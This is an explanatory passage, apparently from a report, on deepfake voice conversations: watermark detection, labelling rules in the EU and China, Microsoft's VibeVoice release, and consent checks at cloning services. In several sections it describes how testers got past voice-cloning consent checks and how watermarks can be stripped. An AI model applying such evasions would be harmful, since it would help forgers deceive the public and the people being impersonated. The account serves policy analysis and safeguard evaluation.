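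A universal reader would be more convenient, but no one has built a good one. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on six watermarking systems and tested it on three others. In one test, it caught only 9% of marked clips and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked ones. In the other, it caught 31% and wrongly flagged 15%. The tests also used unfamiliar languages and accents, which may explain part of the failure. Still, poor results are not surprising, because a watermark is meant to be hard to notice without the matching reader.

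There is also no common registry of watermarks showing where to check each one. The nearest thing is a list, kept by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), of watermarks and similar methods that can reconnect a file with its lost provenance metadata. Fletcher says ElevenLabs would like SynthID added to the list. That could help software recover a clip's history, but only if the company that made the clip participates and provides a working reader.

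San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping a detector's internal files secret, because attackers can use them to defeat the watermark. Google's website is a reasonable compromise, since people can get results without downloading the detector. Google also bans automated bulk checks, which makes attacks harder but prevents fact-checkers from scanning thousands of clips. The site deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a digital fingerprint of each for 24 hours, which matters for journalists with confidential material.

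### When the software finds nothing

Suppose an investigator thinks a recording is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and 40% of fakes carry a mark that the investigator can read. Out of 1,000 such recordings, 500 would be fake and 200 of those would have a readable mark. The other 300 fakes and all 500 genuine recordings would show no mark. The chance that a recording without a readable mark is fake is therefore:

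300 ÷ (300 + 500) = 37.5%

The negative result lowers the chance of a fake only from 50% to 37.5%. If 90% of fakes had a readable mark, the same result would lower the chance to 9%.

The relevant percentage is the share of deceptive fakes that carry a readable watermark, not the share of all synthetic audio that does. Most people who make AI podcasts have no reason to avoid watermarks, but forgers do. Even if nearly all commercial synthetic speech were marked, the share among forged leaks could be much lower.

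According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, none of the company's audio from before June 2026 has a watermark, so a negative result is no evidence of whether a recording from 2025 is an ElevenLabs clone. Watermarking began with free users and some paid features, and the company planned to extend it to all its audio products during July. Speech that other companies' models generate on its platform generally has no watermark.

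Google is inconsistent about what a negative result means. The Gemini help page says that if SynthID isn't found, Google's AI didn't create or edit the image or video, but it also says that a mark can become undetectable after many alterations. The SynthID Detector's FAQ says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI.

Finding a mark is much more informative. If the watermark reader wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine recordings, it would flag 200 fakes in the example above and an average of 0.5 genuine recordings. A flagged recording would then have a 99.8% chance of being fake, assuming that marks appear only on fabricated audio and not on real calls edited with AI.

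When fakes are rare, a detected watermark is good evidence of a fake only if the false positive rate is very low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are fake, and 40 of the fakes have readable marks. At the 1% false positive rate in Juvela's tests, the software would also flag 99 genuine conversations, so only 29% of the flagged conversations would be fake, about the same as with the ordinary detector in the earlier example. At a 0.1% rate, 80% would be fake. Google says its detector very rarely finds marks that aren't there, but it hasn't published the rate, so nobody else can do this calculation for SynthID.

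### Signing genuine recordings

Another approach is to mark authentic recordings instead of synthetic ones. A recorder or phone can sign a hash of the audio file with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check which company's device or app signed the file and whether the file has changed since. Content Credentials, the C2PA's standard for provenance metadata, can store this signature and a history of later edits, each signed by the software that made it.

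A valid signature provides positive evidence that a recording is genuine, which a negative watermark test can't. It also doesn't depend on forgers using companies that watermark their output. A news organisation that signed its interviews, for example, could quickly show that a circulating clip differed from the original.

However, a signature breaks much more easily than a watermark. According to Google's help page, Gemini reports Content Credentials as invalid if someone has edited the file without updating them properly. It may also do so if the file uses an unsupported version of the standard or the app that created the file had a bug. An invalid signature therefore doesn't prove forgery, but it is a reason to ask for the original. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because most existing recordings don't have one.

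A signed file, like any original file, could still be a recording of synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker. Phone calls pose a further problem because each phone captures only its owner's voice directly and receives the other voice as data. If a fraudster calls with a cloned voice, the victim's phone could produce a correctly signed recording of it.

One way to address this is to mark each person's speech at its source. *StreamMark* (2026) describes a watermark for business headsets and online meetings. It is semi-fragile, meaning it should survive ordinary processing but break if someone turns the speech into a deepfake. In tests, the software recovered over 99.8% of the watermark's message after Opus compression and 87% after very heavy MP3 compression. Recovery was also almost perfect after the researchers cut away 70% of the audio. This durability is useful, but it means that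 a short excerpt stripped of its context, like Sortor's 47-second clip of the Talarico call, could keep its mark of authenticity.

Chen and colleagues note that if genuine and synthetic speech carry different watermarks, the same recording could end up with both, and that current systems don't guarantee security against this. Investigators would then need a way to decide which mark to trust.

Privacy is another obstacle, because a signature that identifies a device or its owner could expose a whistleblower. People leaking genuine recordings may therefore have good reason to remove it. If the public learned to reject every unsigned recording, it would reject some genuine leaks too.

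Signing is most useful to people who keep their own recordings. In the supplier's call, the manager could answer the altered version with a signed recording that contains the original "not yet". A politician accused in a wholly invented call has no such recording, because the conversation never took place.

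## Do spoken disclaimers and labels prevent deception?

Spoken disclaimers and labels reduce deception when people notice them, but they don't eliminate it. In one video experiment, a clear warning removed only about half to two-thirds of a fake confession's influence. Most disclosures also disappear when someone cuts a clip from a longer recording, and anyone forging a leaked call will leave them out.

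### Forms of disclosure

Besides adding a spoken disclaimer or provenance metadata, a publisher can disclose that a conversation is synthetic in three main ways:

- A recurring tone is a short, recognisable sound that repeats during the audio.
- A platform label is text that a website or app displays beside the player.
- A description is the publisher's own statement in the title, caption or programme notes.

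China's national standard specifies a tone with the rhythm "short long short short", which is Morse code for "AI", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A tone interrupts a conversation less than a sentence does, but a listener who doesn't know the code won't recognize it as an AI label. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, lets publishers replace the spoken disclaimer with a tone only if they also teach the public what it means.

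Content Credentials, the C2PA's standard for provenance metadata, can label synthetic audio as well as authenticate genuine recordings. A signed manifest holds the metadata and can record, for example, that generative AI made the file. Anyone who checks the manifest still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

China requires simpler metadata, in a text field named "AIGC" that gives the company's name, a reference number and a code showing whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. The standard allows but doesn't require protection against tampering.

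### From a full programme to a radio clip

Suppose a publisher posts a 20-minute synthetic conversation with every kind of disclosure, including a three-second spoken reminder every five minutes. A listener downloads it, saves 30 seconds from the middle as a new file and sends that to a friend through a messaging app. The friend passes it to a radio station, which plays it on air. The likely results are:

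| Disclosure | Posted in full | Cut to 30 seconds | Sent by messaging app | Played on radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken disclaimer at the start | Present | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Reminder every five minutes | Present | 9% chance of survival | Survives if in the clip | Survives if in the clip |
| Platform label | Present | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Description | Present | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| C2PA metadata | Present if the platform keeps it | Survives if the editing program supports it | Often lost | Lost |

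The 9% figure assumes that the listener cuts the clip at random. To contain a whole three-second reminder, a 30-second clip must start no more than 27 seconds before it:

27 ÷ 300 = 9%

To guarantee a reminder in every 30-second clip, the publisher would need one every 27 seconds, or about 44 reminders, which would take up more than two minutes of the programme. A one-second tone every 29 seconds would take up about 40 seconds in total, so tones are much more practical. But someone could still cut either the reminders or the tones out of the clip.

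DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out that each program that handles a file may preserve its metadata, overwrite it or make it unreadable. A radio broadcast carries only the sound, so even intact metadata can help only if someone at the station checks it before the recording airs. An inaudible watermark may survive longer, but someone still has to look for it.

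Sending the friend a link to the original page instead of a file could have preserved most of the disclosures. The radio presenter could also announce that the conversation is synthetic, but would have no way of knowing this from the clip.

### Do warnings change what people believe?

The best evidence on warnings comes from video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a fake video after learning it is fake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video, staged as secret footage from a bar, in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. The researchers made a real version with an actor and a fake version with another actor's face.

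Before the video, some participants saw a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others saw a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group got no warning and watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty) and explained their answers:

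| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Fake, general warning | 0.73 | 63% |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | 82% |
| Real, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 66% |
| Control | −0.29 | 10% |

The specific warning cut the share of people who relied on the fake from 86% to 47%, still well above the control group's 10%. The warning removed about half of the fake's influence by this measure and about 63% by the average ratings. These figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

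Some people relied on the video even though they thought it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake with a specific warning said afterwards that they thought it was a deepfake. More than half of those 52 still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The warning reduced the share of people who believed the confession because of the video from 88% to 56%.

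These results probably overstate how much people would rely on a known fake in real life. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had no other facts about him and may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this problem. But their participants also saw the warning on its own just before the video, whereas someone who plays a podcast while cooking could easily miss a disclaimer in the first five seconds.

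Research on video has found similar results. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, found in an experiment that fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. Another experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake witness who accused someone else of a crime, which is closer to a forged conversation about a third person. Giving people extra reasons to distrust the witness didn't make the warning work better.

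Labels may reduce belief more than sharing. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels made people believe online content less but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it. This makes sense if people share things because they are funny or support their side. A label could therefore convince the first listener that a recording is fabricated and still not stop the clip from reaching others without the label.

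### Effects on genuine and unlabelled recordings

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine recordings. In the second Carter experiment, a general warning didn't make participants significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of his guilt even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. A false specific warning on the real video reduced the share of participants who relied on the video from 90% to 66%. A platform that wrongly labels a genuine leak as fake could give the person recorded a liar's dividend even if that person never denies it.

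Labels on some items can also make the others seem more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, reports two experiments on news headlines with more than 6,000 people. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, and were more willing to consider sharing them. The effect disappeared when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing warning no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline.

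The same could happen with audio. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations on a platform are synthetic and 90 of those carry labels. Only 10 of the 910 unlabelled conversations are synthetic, or about 1%, compared with 10% of all conversations, so people are right to trust an unlabelled conversation more on average. But those 10 probably include the ones that someone made to deceive. A platform could reduce the problem by stating that it hasn't checked unlabelled audio.

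### A label that is easy to miss

In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second advertisement with a realistic AI version of James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate later targeted by the hospital rumour. The fake Talarico reads excerpts from the candidate's real tweets and adds admiring comments, such as "oh, this one is so touching". There is no evidence that the real Talarico made these comments.

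The advertisement had an "AI GENERATED" label in small text in the bottom right corner, CNN's Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. The label appears for about three seconds near the start, becomes even smaller and fainter for more than a minute, then returns to its earlier size for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher, said he didn't notice it when he first watched. If an expert on fakes can miss the label, many people scrolling on their phones will too.

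A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the video as a way to visualise "Talarico's real words", but had no comment on the added remarks. Even viewers who notice the "AI GENERATED" label can't tell from it which words are real. A narrator calls the video a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end, which makes the invented comments more misleading because it suggests a performance of an existing text. The EU code encourages publishers to say what AI has changed, and that would have been more useful here than a larger label.

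Anyone who heard the video advertisement from another room, or heard a clip of it on the radio, would miss its on-screen label. A spoken disclaimer can be just as easy to miss if the publisher speeds it up or plays loud music over it. To try to prevent this, China's standard requires a normal speaking rate, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute, and wording that includes "AI" and either "generated" or "synthetic".

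### Who has to label synthetic audio?

The EU and China both now require labels, but they give the work to different people:

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Marks output so that software can recognise it | Adds metadata and, where the service could mislead people, a label they can notice |
| Person or organisation using the AI | Labels deep fakes, unless the use is purely personal | Declares and labels AI content when posting it online |
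| Platform | Has no labelling duty under the AI Act for other people's content | Checks for AI content and labels it |
| Form of audio label | Under the voluntary code, a disclaimer or tone at the start, with reminders where appropriate | Speech or the Morse rhythm at the start, middle or end |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Depends on other laws |

Article 50 of the AI Act sets the EU's labeling rules. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an inaudible watermark or metadata can satisfy the AI company's duty but not the publisher's, because the audience must be able to notice the label without special tools. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

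Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but didn't delay the duty to label deep fakes. Publishers don't have to label deep fakes made before 2 August.

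The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. AI companies that sign it agree to use both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark for audio, because neither is reliable enough alone. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page. Google is one of them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

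Broadcasters and advertisers have objected to repeated audio labels. egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* argues that the law only sets a deadline for the first disclosure, and that constant reminders would disrupt listening and teach people to ignore labels. The final guidelines still call for later reminders, where possible, if people are likely to miss the beginning. For long conversations, the Commission has the better argument, because a label played only at the start does little for anyone who joins halfway through, though egta is right that reminders every 27 seconds would be unbearable.

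The EU rules have several exceptions:

- Police and other authorities don't have to label deep fakes if the law authorises them to use the AI to detect or investigate crimes.
- Obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the end credits.
- AI companies don't have to mark the results of standard editing. Removing hiss from a real call would normally qualify, but changing "not yet" to "go ahead" would not.
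- A developer who releases only an open-source model, not a complete AI system, has no duty to mark its output. A company that builds a speech service on the model does.
- People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label what they make.

The personal exception is the most important one for fabricated recordings. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines denied this exception to someone who shared a deep fake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final version instead lists deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as exempt. A private person can now post a fake political conversation without breaking Article 50, though other laws may still apply.

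The labeling duty also doesn't cover people who only share someone else's fake. If the Slovak recording appeared today, Article 50 might not require a label from anyone identifiable. Nobody has shown that the politicians who spread it had made it, and its anonymous maker would be very unlikely to add a label voluntarily.

Companies that break the EU rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

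China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also cover sharing. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform has to check each file and choose one of three labels:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells users that it is.
2. If the metadata doesn't, but the person posting it declares AI use, the platform tells users that it may be AI-generated.
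3. If neither applies, but the platform finds another label or signs of AI generation, it tells users that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, asks creators to declare AI use and uses detection software when they don't, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Detection could restore a label to a clip that lost one, a step that the EU rules leave optional for platforms. However, the label for suspected AI content depends on detectors, which make many mistakes on social media audio. If a platform puts that label on a genuine recording, the Carter experiment suggests that people will believe the recording less.

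The Chinese rules also have a large exception. A company can give a user audio without an audible or visible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the file, and the rules forbid maliciously removing or faking labels. This exception lets film-makers get clean audio, but it also lets forgers get a file with no audible label, so they only have to delete the metadata. The Measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

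### Are labels worthwhile if forgers leave them out?

Labelling rules do little against the most harmful fabricated recordings, because people who want to deceive won't use labels. A spoken disclaimer such as "This segment was generated by AI" would ruin a fake leak, so a forger will cut it out or use a tool that doesn't add it.

But many synthetic recordings mislead people even though their makers didn't intend to deceive anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of the 78 election deepfakes they examined, and a joke or demonstration can fool people once it is shared away from its original page. These makers have little reason to refuse a label, so the main problem is keeping it attached. A recurring tone or a platform that reads metadata would help more than a longer disclaimer at the start.

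When honest publishers label their synthetic audio, deceptive fakes also become easier to find. Suppose a platform has 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmless AI podcasts, 10 are deceptive fakes and the rest are genuine. A detector that catches 82.5% of synthetic conversations and wrongly flags 2.2% of genuine ones, as Wav2Vec 2.0 did on two-speaker clips, would flag about 1,030. If all the podcasts were labeled, the platform could set them aside and check only about 206 flagged conversations, including about eight of the 10 fakes. The others would be genuine.

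A clear norm may also change how respectable organisations behave. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that political campaigns seem to be moving from covert use of synthetic media to open use with disclosure. The Talarico advertisement shows that a campaign can follow this norm with a label that hardly anyone sees. A rule that specifies a label's volume, duration and frequency is harder to satisfy in this way than one that only requires a label.

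## Can developers' rules and the law stop deceptive use?

Developers' rules and the law can stop some deceptive use, mainly by people a company or court can identify. They do much less against someone who runs a downloaded model at home and posts the result anonymously. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice's code 11 days after releasing it, but others had already copied it, and those copies are still available.

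### The release and withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft's model card limited VibeVoice to research. It barred users from cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", even for satire. It also barred them from creating "audio presented as genuine recordings of real people or events" and from using the model to change voices live on phone and video calls.

But Microsoft published the model under the MIT License, one of the most permissive software licences. The licence, as reproduced in *VibeVoice ComfyUI*, an add-on for a popular AI program, lets anyone use the software "without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright notice. In the model card, Microsoft says it has not "licensed" the forbidden uses, which seems to contradict the licence. A court might have to decide which text prevails, but Microsoft would first have to find out who had broken the rules.

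The main dates come from Microsoft's project page and from a community fork, a separately maintained copy of Microsoft's code:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft releases VibeVoice |
| 26 August | Microsoft releases the weights of the larger version |
| 4 September | Volunteers make a backup after the original project disappears |
| 5 September | The project page returns without the speech-generation code |
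| 3 December | Microsoft releases a real-time model with prepared voices |

Microsoft said in its notice of 5 September that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave no examples, so it is unclear whether the misuse included fabricated conversations. According to a copy of the page from December 2025, Microsoft originally also said the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could never have met this condition for copies on other people's computers. The current notice omits the condition and says only that Microsoft removed the code.

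The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still offered the smaller model's weights about a year after the upload. An early listing on Microsoft's profile there showed 255,000 beside that model, apparently its download count. The number of users was probably much lower, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

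The larger model remained available through copies. AEmotion Studio runs a mirror of Microsoft's models that includes a copy uploaded on 4 September, and has restored the missing code from the community fork. When compressed, the model runs in about 8 GB of memory, so it fits on many home graphics cards. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts the larger model for one of the most widely used AI software libraries. Its page shows how to clone a different voice for each speaker in a podcast and repeats Microsoft's rules against impersonation.

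People don't need their own graphics card to run the model, because Replicate offers it online for about $0.10 a run on its *microsoft/vibevoice* page. Unlike a copy on a home computer, an online service can at least keep records of its customers.

### Do the safeguards survive in copies?

According to Microsoft's model card, the company embedded a spoken disclaimer "automatically into every synthesized audio file", added an inaudible watermark, and logged requests in hashed form. Every copy of the model should keep the disclaimer and watermark if they are part of its weights, but if separate software adds them, anyone can leave that software out. AEmotion Studio says that all three safeguards are "baked into the released weights", but it offers no evidence.

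The claim can't be true of logging, because a model's weights are only numbers. Other software would have to send Microsoft a record of what someone generates.

*VibeVoice Gradio Demo*, a copy of the program that runs the model through a simple web page, shows what happens when someone generates a conversation:

1. The program finds every audio file in a folder called "voices".
2. The user chooses a voice for each speaker and pastes in a script.
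3. The program passes the script and the voice samples to the model.
4. It converts the model's output into a standard audio format.
5. It plays the audio and offers the finished file for download.

None of these steps checks consent, adds a disclaimer or watermark, or contacts Microsoft. The program's "Generation Log" only reports progress on the user's own screen. The help text in a companion program uses "Bill Gates" as an example of a speaker's name, although that doesn't mean the release included a clone of his voice.

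The disclaimer and watermark could still be built into the model's weights. For the disclaimer, Microsoft would have had to train the model to speak a sentence that isn't in the script, and the model card's account of the training doesn't mention this. A watermark in the weights is more plausible, since other developers have built watermarks into the part of a model that produces the sound, but the card doesn't mention this either. The card most likely describes safeguards on a demonstration that Microsoft ran on its own servers.

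Anyone with a copy of the model can check for the disclaimer by generating a clip and listening to it. The watermark is much harder to check. According to the model card, it lets third parties verify where audio came from, but the card gives them an email address instead of a public tool.

Hashed logs would have limited value even on Microsoft's servers. If Microsoft hashed each whole request, it could spot someone submitting the same script repeatedly, but changing one comma would produce a different hash and avoid detection. Nobody can recover the script from its hash, so an investigator with a suspicious recording would have to guess the exact request to find a match.

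Other open models have similar weaknesses. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) notes that Chatterbox, a voice-cloning model from the company Resemble AI, comes with a watermark switched on by default. In *Watermark*, a user called eugenc33 compared this to giving away a sandwich after carving your initials into the bread. Resemble AI replied that people could use voice cloning for fraud, and that anyone who disliked the watermark didn't have to use the software. The default is worthwhile because many people will never change it, but a forger can switch the watermark off.

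A safeguard inside the model would be harder to remove. In *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs*, Zhao, Meng and colleagues (2025) train open models to reject voice samples that contain a watermark. A broadcaster could watermark its interviews, for example, so that these models would not clone the guests' voices. However, this can't protect unmarked recordings that are already public, and a forger could choose a model without the safeguard.

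### A model with prepared voices

Microsoft was more cautious with its real-time model, VibeVoice-Realtime. The model speaks in one voice at a time, and users have to choose from a set of prepared voices or contact Microsoft if they want another. The company said it used prepared voices partly "to mitigate deepfake risks" and partly to make the model respond faster.

Each prepared voice is a saved copy of the model's internal calculations after it has processed a voice sample. According to AEmotion Studio's mirror, which has 25 of these voices, Microsoft hasn't released the part needed to make more. Without that part, a user can't clone a voice just by putting a new file in a folder, so this is a stronger safeguard than a rule in a model card.

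Someone with enough skill could get around the restriction by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in a prepared voice until the output resembled a particular person. But a forger would have little reason to do this while the older VibeVoice models are available. The restriction also affects honest users, such as someone who is losing the ability to speak and wants a synthetic version of their own voice.

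### What hosted services can check

A company that runs a model on its own computers has much more control. It receives the voice samples and the script, knows something about the customer, and can refuse a request or close an account.

The big companies' rules already forbid most fabricated recordings of real people. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban using a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy on generative AI bans impersonating someone to deceive people without clear disclosure, and ElevenLabs bans deceptive impersonation too. The companies differ more in how they enforce these rules:

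| Control | What it can do | How a forger might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Records the user's promise that they have permission | Lie |
| Spoken consent | Checks that the voice in the sample also reads a set statement | Use another tool to clone the voice reading it |
| Blocked voices | Rejects samples that match a list of well-known people | Choose someone who isn't on the list |
| Payment or identity check | Connects an account with a person | Use a stolen card or someone else's account |
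| Tracing | Connects a recording with the account that made it | Use a different service or an open model |
| Account ban | Stops further use of the account | Open another account |

OpenAI was unusually cautious with Voice Engine, a system that can clone a voice from a 15-second sample. When it announced the system in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also proposed a list of prominent people whose voices such systems should refuse to clone.

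Google Cloud's Instant Custom Voice, introduced in 2025, was available only to approved customers, and the speaker had to record a consent statement. Microsoft has similar requirements for custom voices on Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft can enforce the consent rule for paying Azure customers, but it could only ask users of its open model to get consent.

ElevenLabs has required users making a high-quality "professional" clone to verify that the voice is their own by reading a prompt aloud. Users making an instant clone only had to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. In early 2024 the company began blocking clones of leading candidates in American and British elections.

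Consent checks protect people whose voices others want to clone, but they can't show how a customer will present the finished audio. Two actors could agree to have their voices cloned, and a customer could then post an invented quarrel between them as a genuine leak. Someone who took part in a real call could also pass a check for their own voice and then change what they said in the recording.

A hosted service can also look for suspicious scripts. A request to make a familiar voice ask for bail money is fairly easy to flag, but the script for a fake conversation between two politicians may look just like a scene from a drama. An automatic filter would therefore either miss many fakes or block much fiction.

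### How well did the checks work?

In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *AI Voice Cloning*, a review of six voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of the six. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

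Descript made users record a consent statement. Resemble AI required live audio for a user's first clone, although Consumer Reports noted that someone could play a recording from a computer instead. Four companies, including Descript, asked only for a name and an email address to open an account.

A forger can choose the weakest service. Because four of the six products are permissive, someone who tried them in any order would succeed by the third attempt. A company that improves its checks will therefore protect its own reputation more than it protects the public, unless most of its competitors do the same.

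In an earlier study, published in 2024 as *Attack of the Voice Clones*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to make six tools imitate eight well-known politicians. The tools produced convincing clips in 193 of 240 tests, or 80%. ElevenLabs blocked imitations of the American and British politicians but not of all the European ones. Some other tools required a spoken consent statement, but the researchers got past this by generating the statement with a tool that had no such requirement.

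This test shows how one careless service can undermine a more careful one. An open model has the same effect, and nobody can cut off a forger's access to it. Both reviews are old for this market, and companies may have tightened their checks since. ElevenLabs, for instance, adopted Google's SynthID watermark in 2026. But newer checks would still have trouble telling a live speaker from a good clone played into the microphone.

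Consumer Reports recommended that companies verify consent with a unique script, collect payment details, watermark their audio and block clones of prominent people. It also suggested they consider supervising voice cloning instead of leaving it entirely to customers. Supervision would probably prevent more misuse than another tick-box, but it would raise prices and slow cloning for people with a legitimate need.

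### Open release or withholding

VibeVoice is often presented as a simple case for keeping speech models closed. There are good arguments on both sides.

The main argument for open release is that outsiders can examine the model. Sharma and Wang, for example, included VibeVoice in their tests of detectors. A company that offers its model only through a website may ban this kind of testing or change the model halfway through an experiment. With open weights, other researchers can repeat the work on the same version.

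Open models also give people more choice and privacy. A person with motor neurone disease can preserve their voice without sending recordings to a company, and a small developer can build a podcast tool without depending on a competitor's prices. A hosted service may close or stop supporting a language, but users can keep using a downloaded model as long as they have a computer that runs it.

The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. A company that discovers misuse of a hosted service can quickly fix it for everyone, but after an open release it can only change the official version. Microsoft withdrew its code after less than two weeks of public use, but people had already copied it.

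Developers can choose not to release a model. In 2023 Meta described its speech model Voicebox but didn't release it or its code because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to give the public access to VALL-E 2, another voice-cloning model. Both companies still published research papers, so other scientists could learn from the methods, though they couldn't easily check the results.

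Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the important question is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do. Before VibeVoice, a forger could already clone two voices separately and join the lines, which may be enough for a short, muffled "leak". VibeVoice added longer and more coherent conversation. Two open models that do similar things, FireRedTTS-2 and SoulX-Podcast, appeared later in the year VibeVoice was released, so deleting every copy of VibeVoice now would probably reduce the risk very little.

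Each developer can argue that its model adds little to what others have already released, even if the releases together make forgery much easier. The developer of the first open model with a dangerous new ability can't make this argument. On that basis, Microsoft had a better reason to delay VibeVoice in August 2025 than it would have to withhold the same model today.

Developers can also release a model in stages. They could first give sample recordings to researchers who build detectors, then publish a model with preset voices, and add voice cloning only if early use causes few problems. Microsoft released its models in the opposite order. Its more restricted model came three months after one that could copy anyone's voice from a short recording, so the restriction had much less effect than it could have.

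### Fraud and defamation

Many deceptive uses were illegal before voice cloning existed. Using a fake call to obtain money is fraud, whether the voices come from a model or human impressionists. These laws still apply when the technology changes, and prosecutors don't have to prove how someone made the audio.

Defamation law also applies to many fabricated conversations, because they falsely attribute damaging statements to someone. If a fake has two speakers, both of the people imitated may have a claim. For example, if one voice accuses the other of taking bribes, the person accused can object to the accusation, and the supposed accuser can object to being made to look like a liar or a conspirator.

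A fake recording can mislead voters without defaming anybody. Suppose a fake has a candidate telling an adviser that taxes will have to rise. Many people sincerely hold that view, so a court might not consider it damaging to the candidate's reputation, even if it loses them the election. The fake clips in which the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka seemed to promise higher beer prices raise a similar problem.

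People who share a fake are harder to hold responsible than its maker. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts. The person who invented a conversation knew it was false, but someone who reposts it can say they believed it, and wording like Peter Marček's "If this recording is real" may help them. American law also generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

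### AI voices in robocalls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio. The magician said making it took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. After security researchers linked the recording to ElevenLabs' technology, the company suspended the account used to make it.

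On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone calls, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

The ruling came too late to cover the Biden calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September, but for falsifying the caller's number. A phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he had admitted arranging the calls and the voice was clearly synthetic.

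The ruling also covers only calls to people's phones, so it doesn't apply to a fabricated conversation posted on Facebook or Telegram. The Supreme Court weakened the ruling slightly in June 2025 by deciding, in another case, that trial courts needn't accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. Courts may still agree with the FCC, whose reading is sensible, but callers can now challenge it in each lawsuit.

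### Election and voice-likeness laws

More than half of American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and several states have separate laws that protect a person's voice. Congress and the Danish government have considered broader rights:

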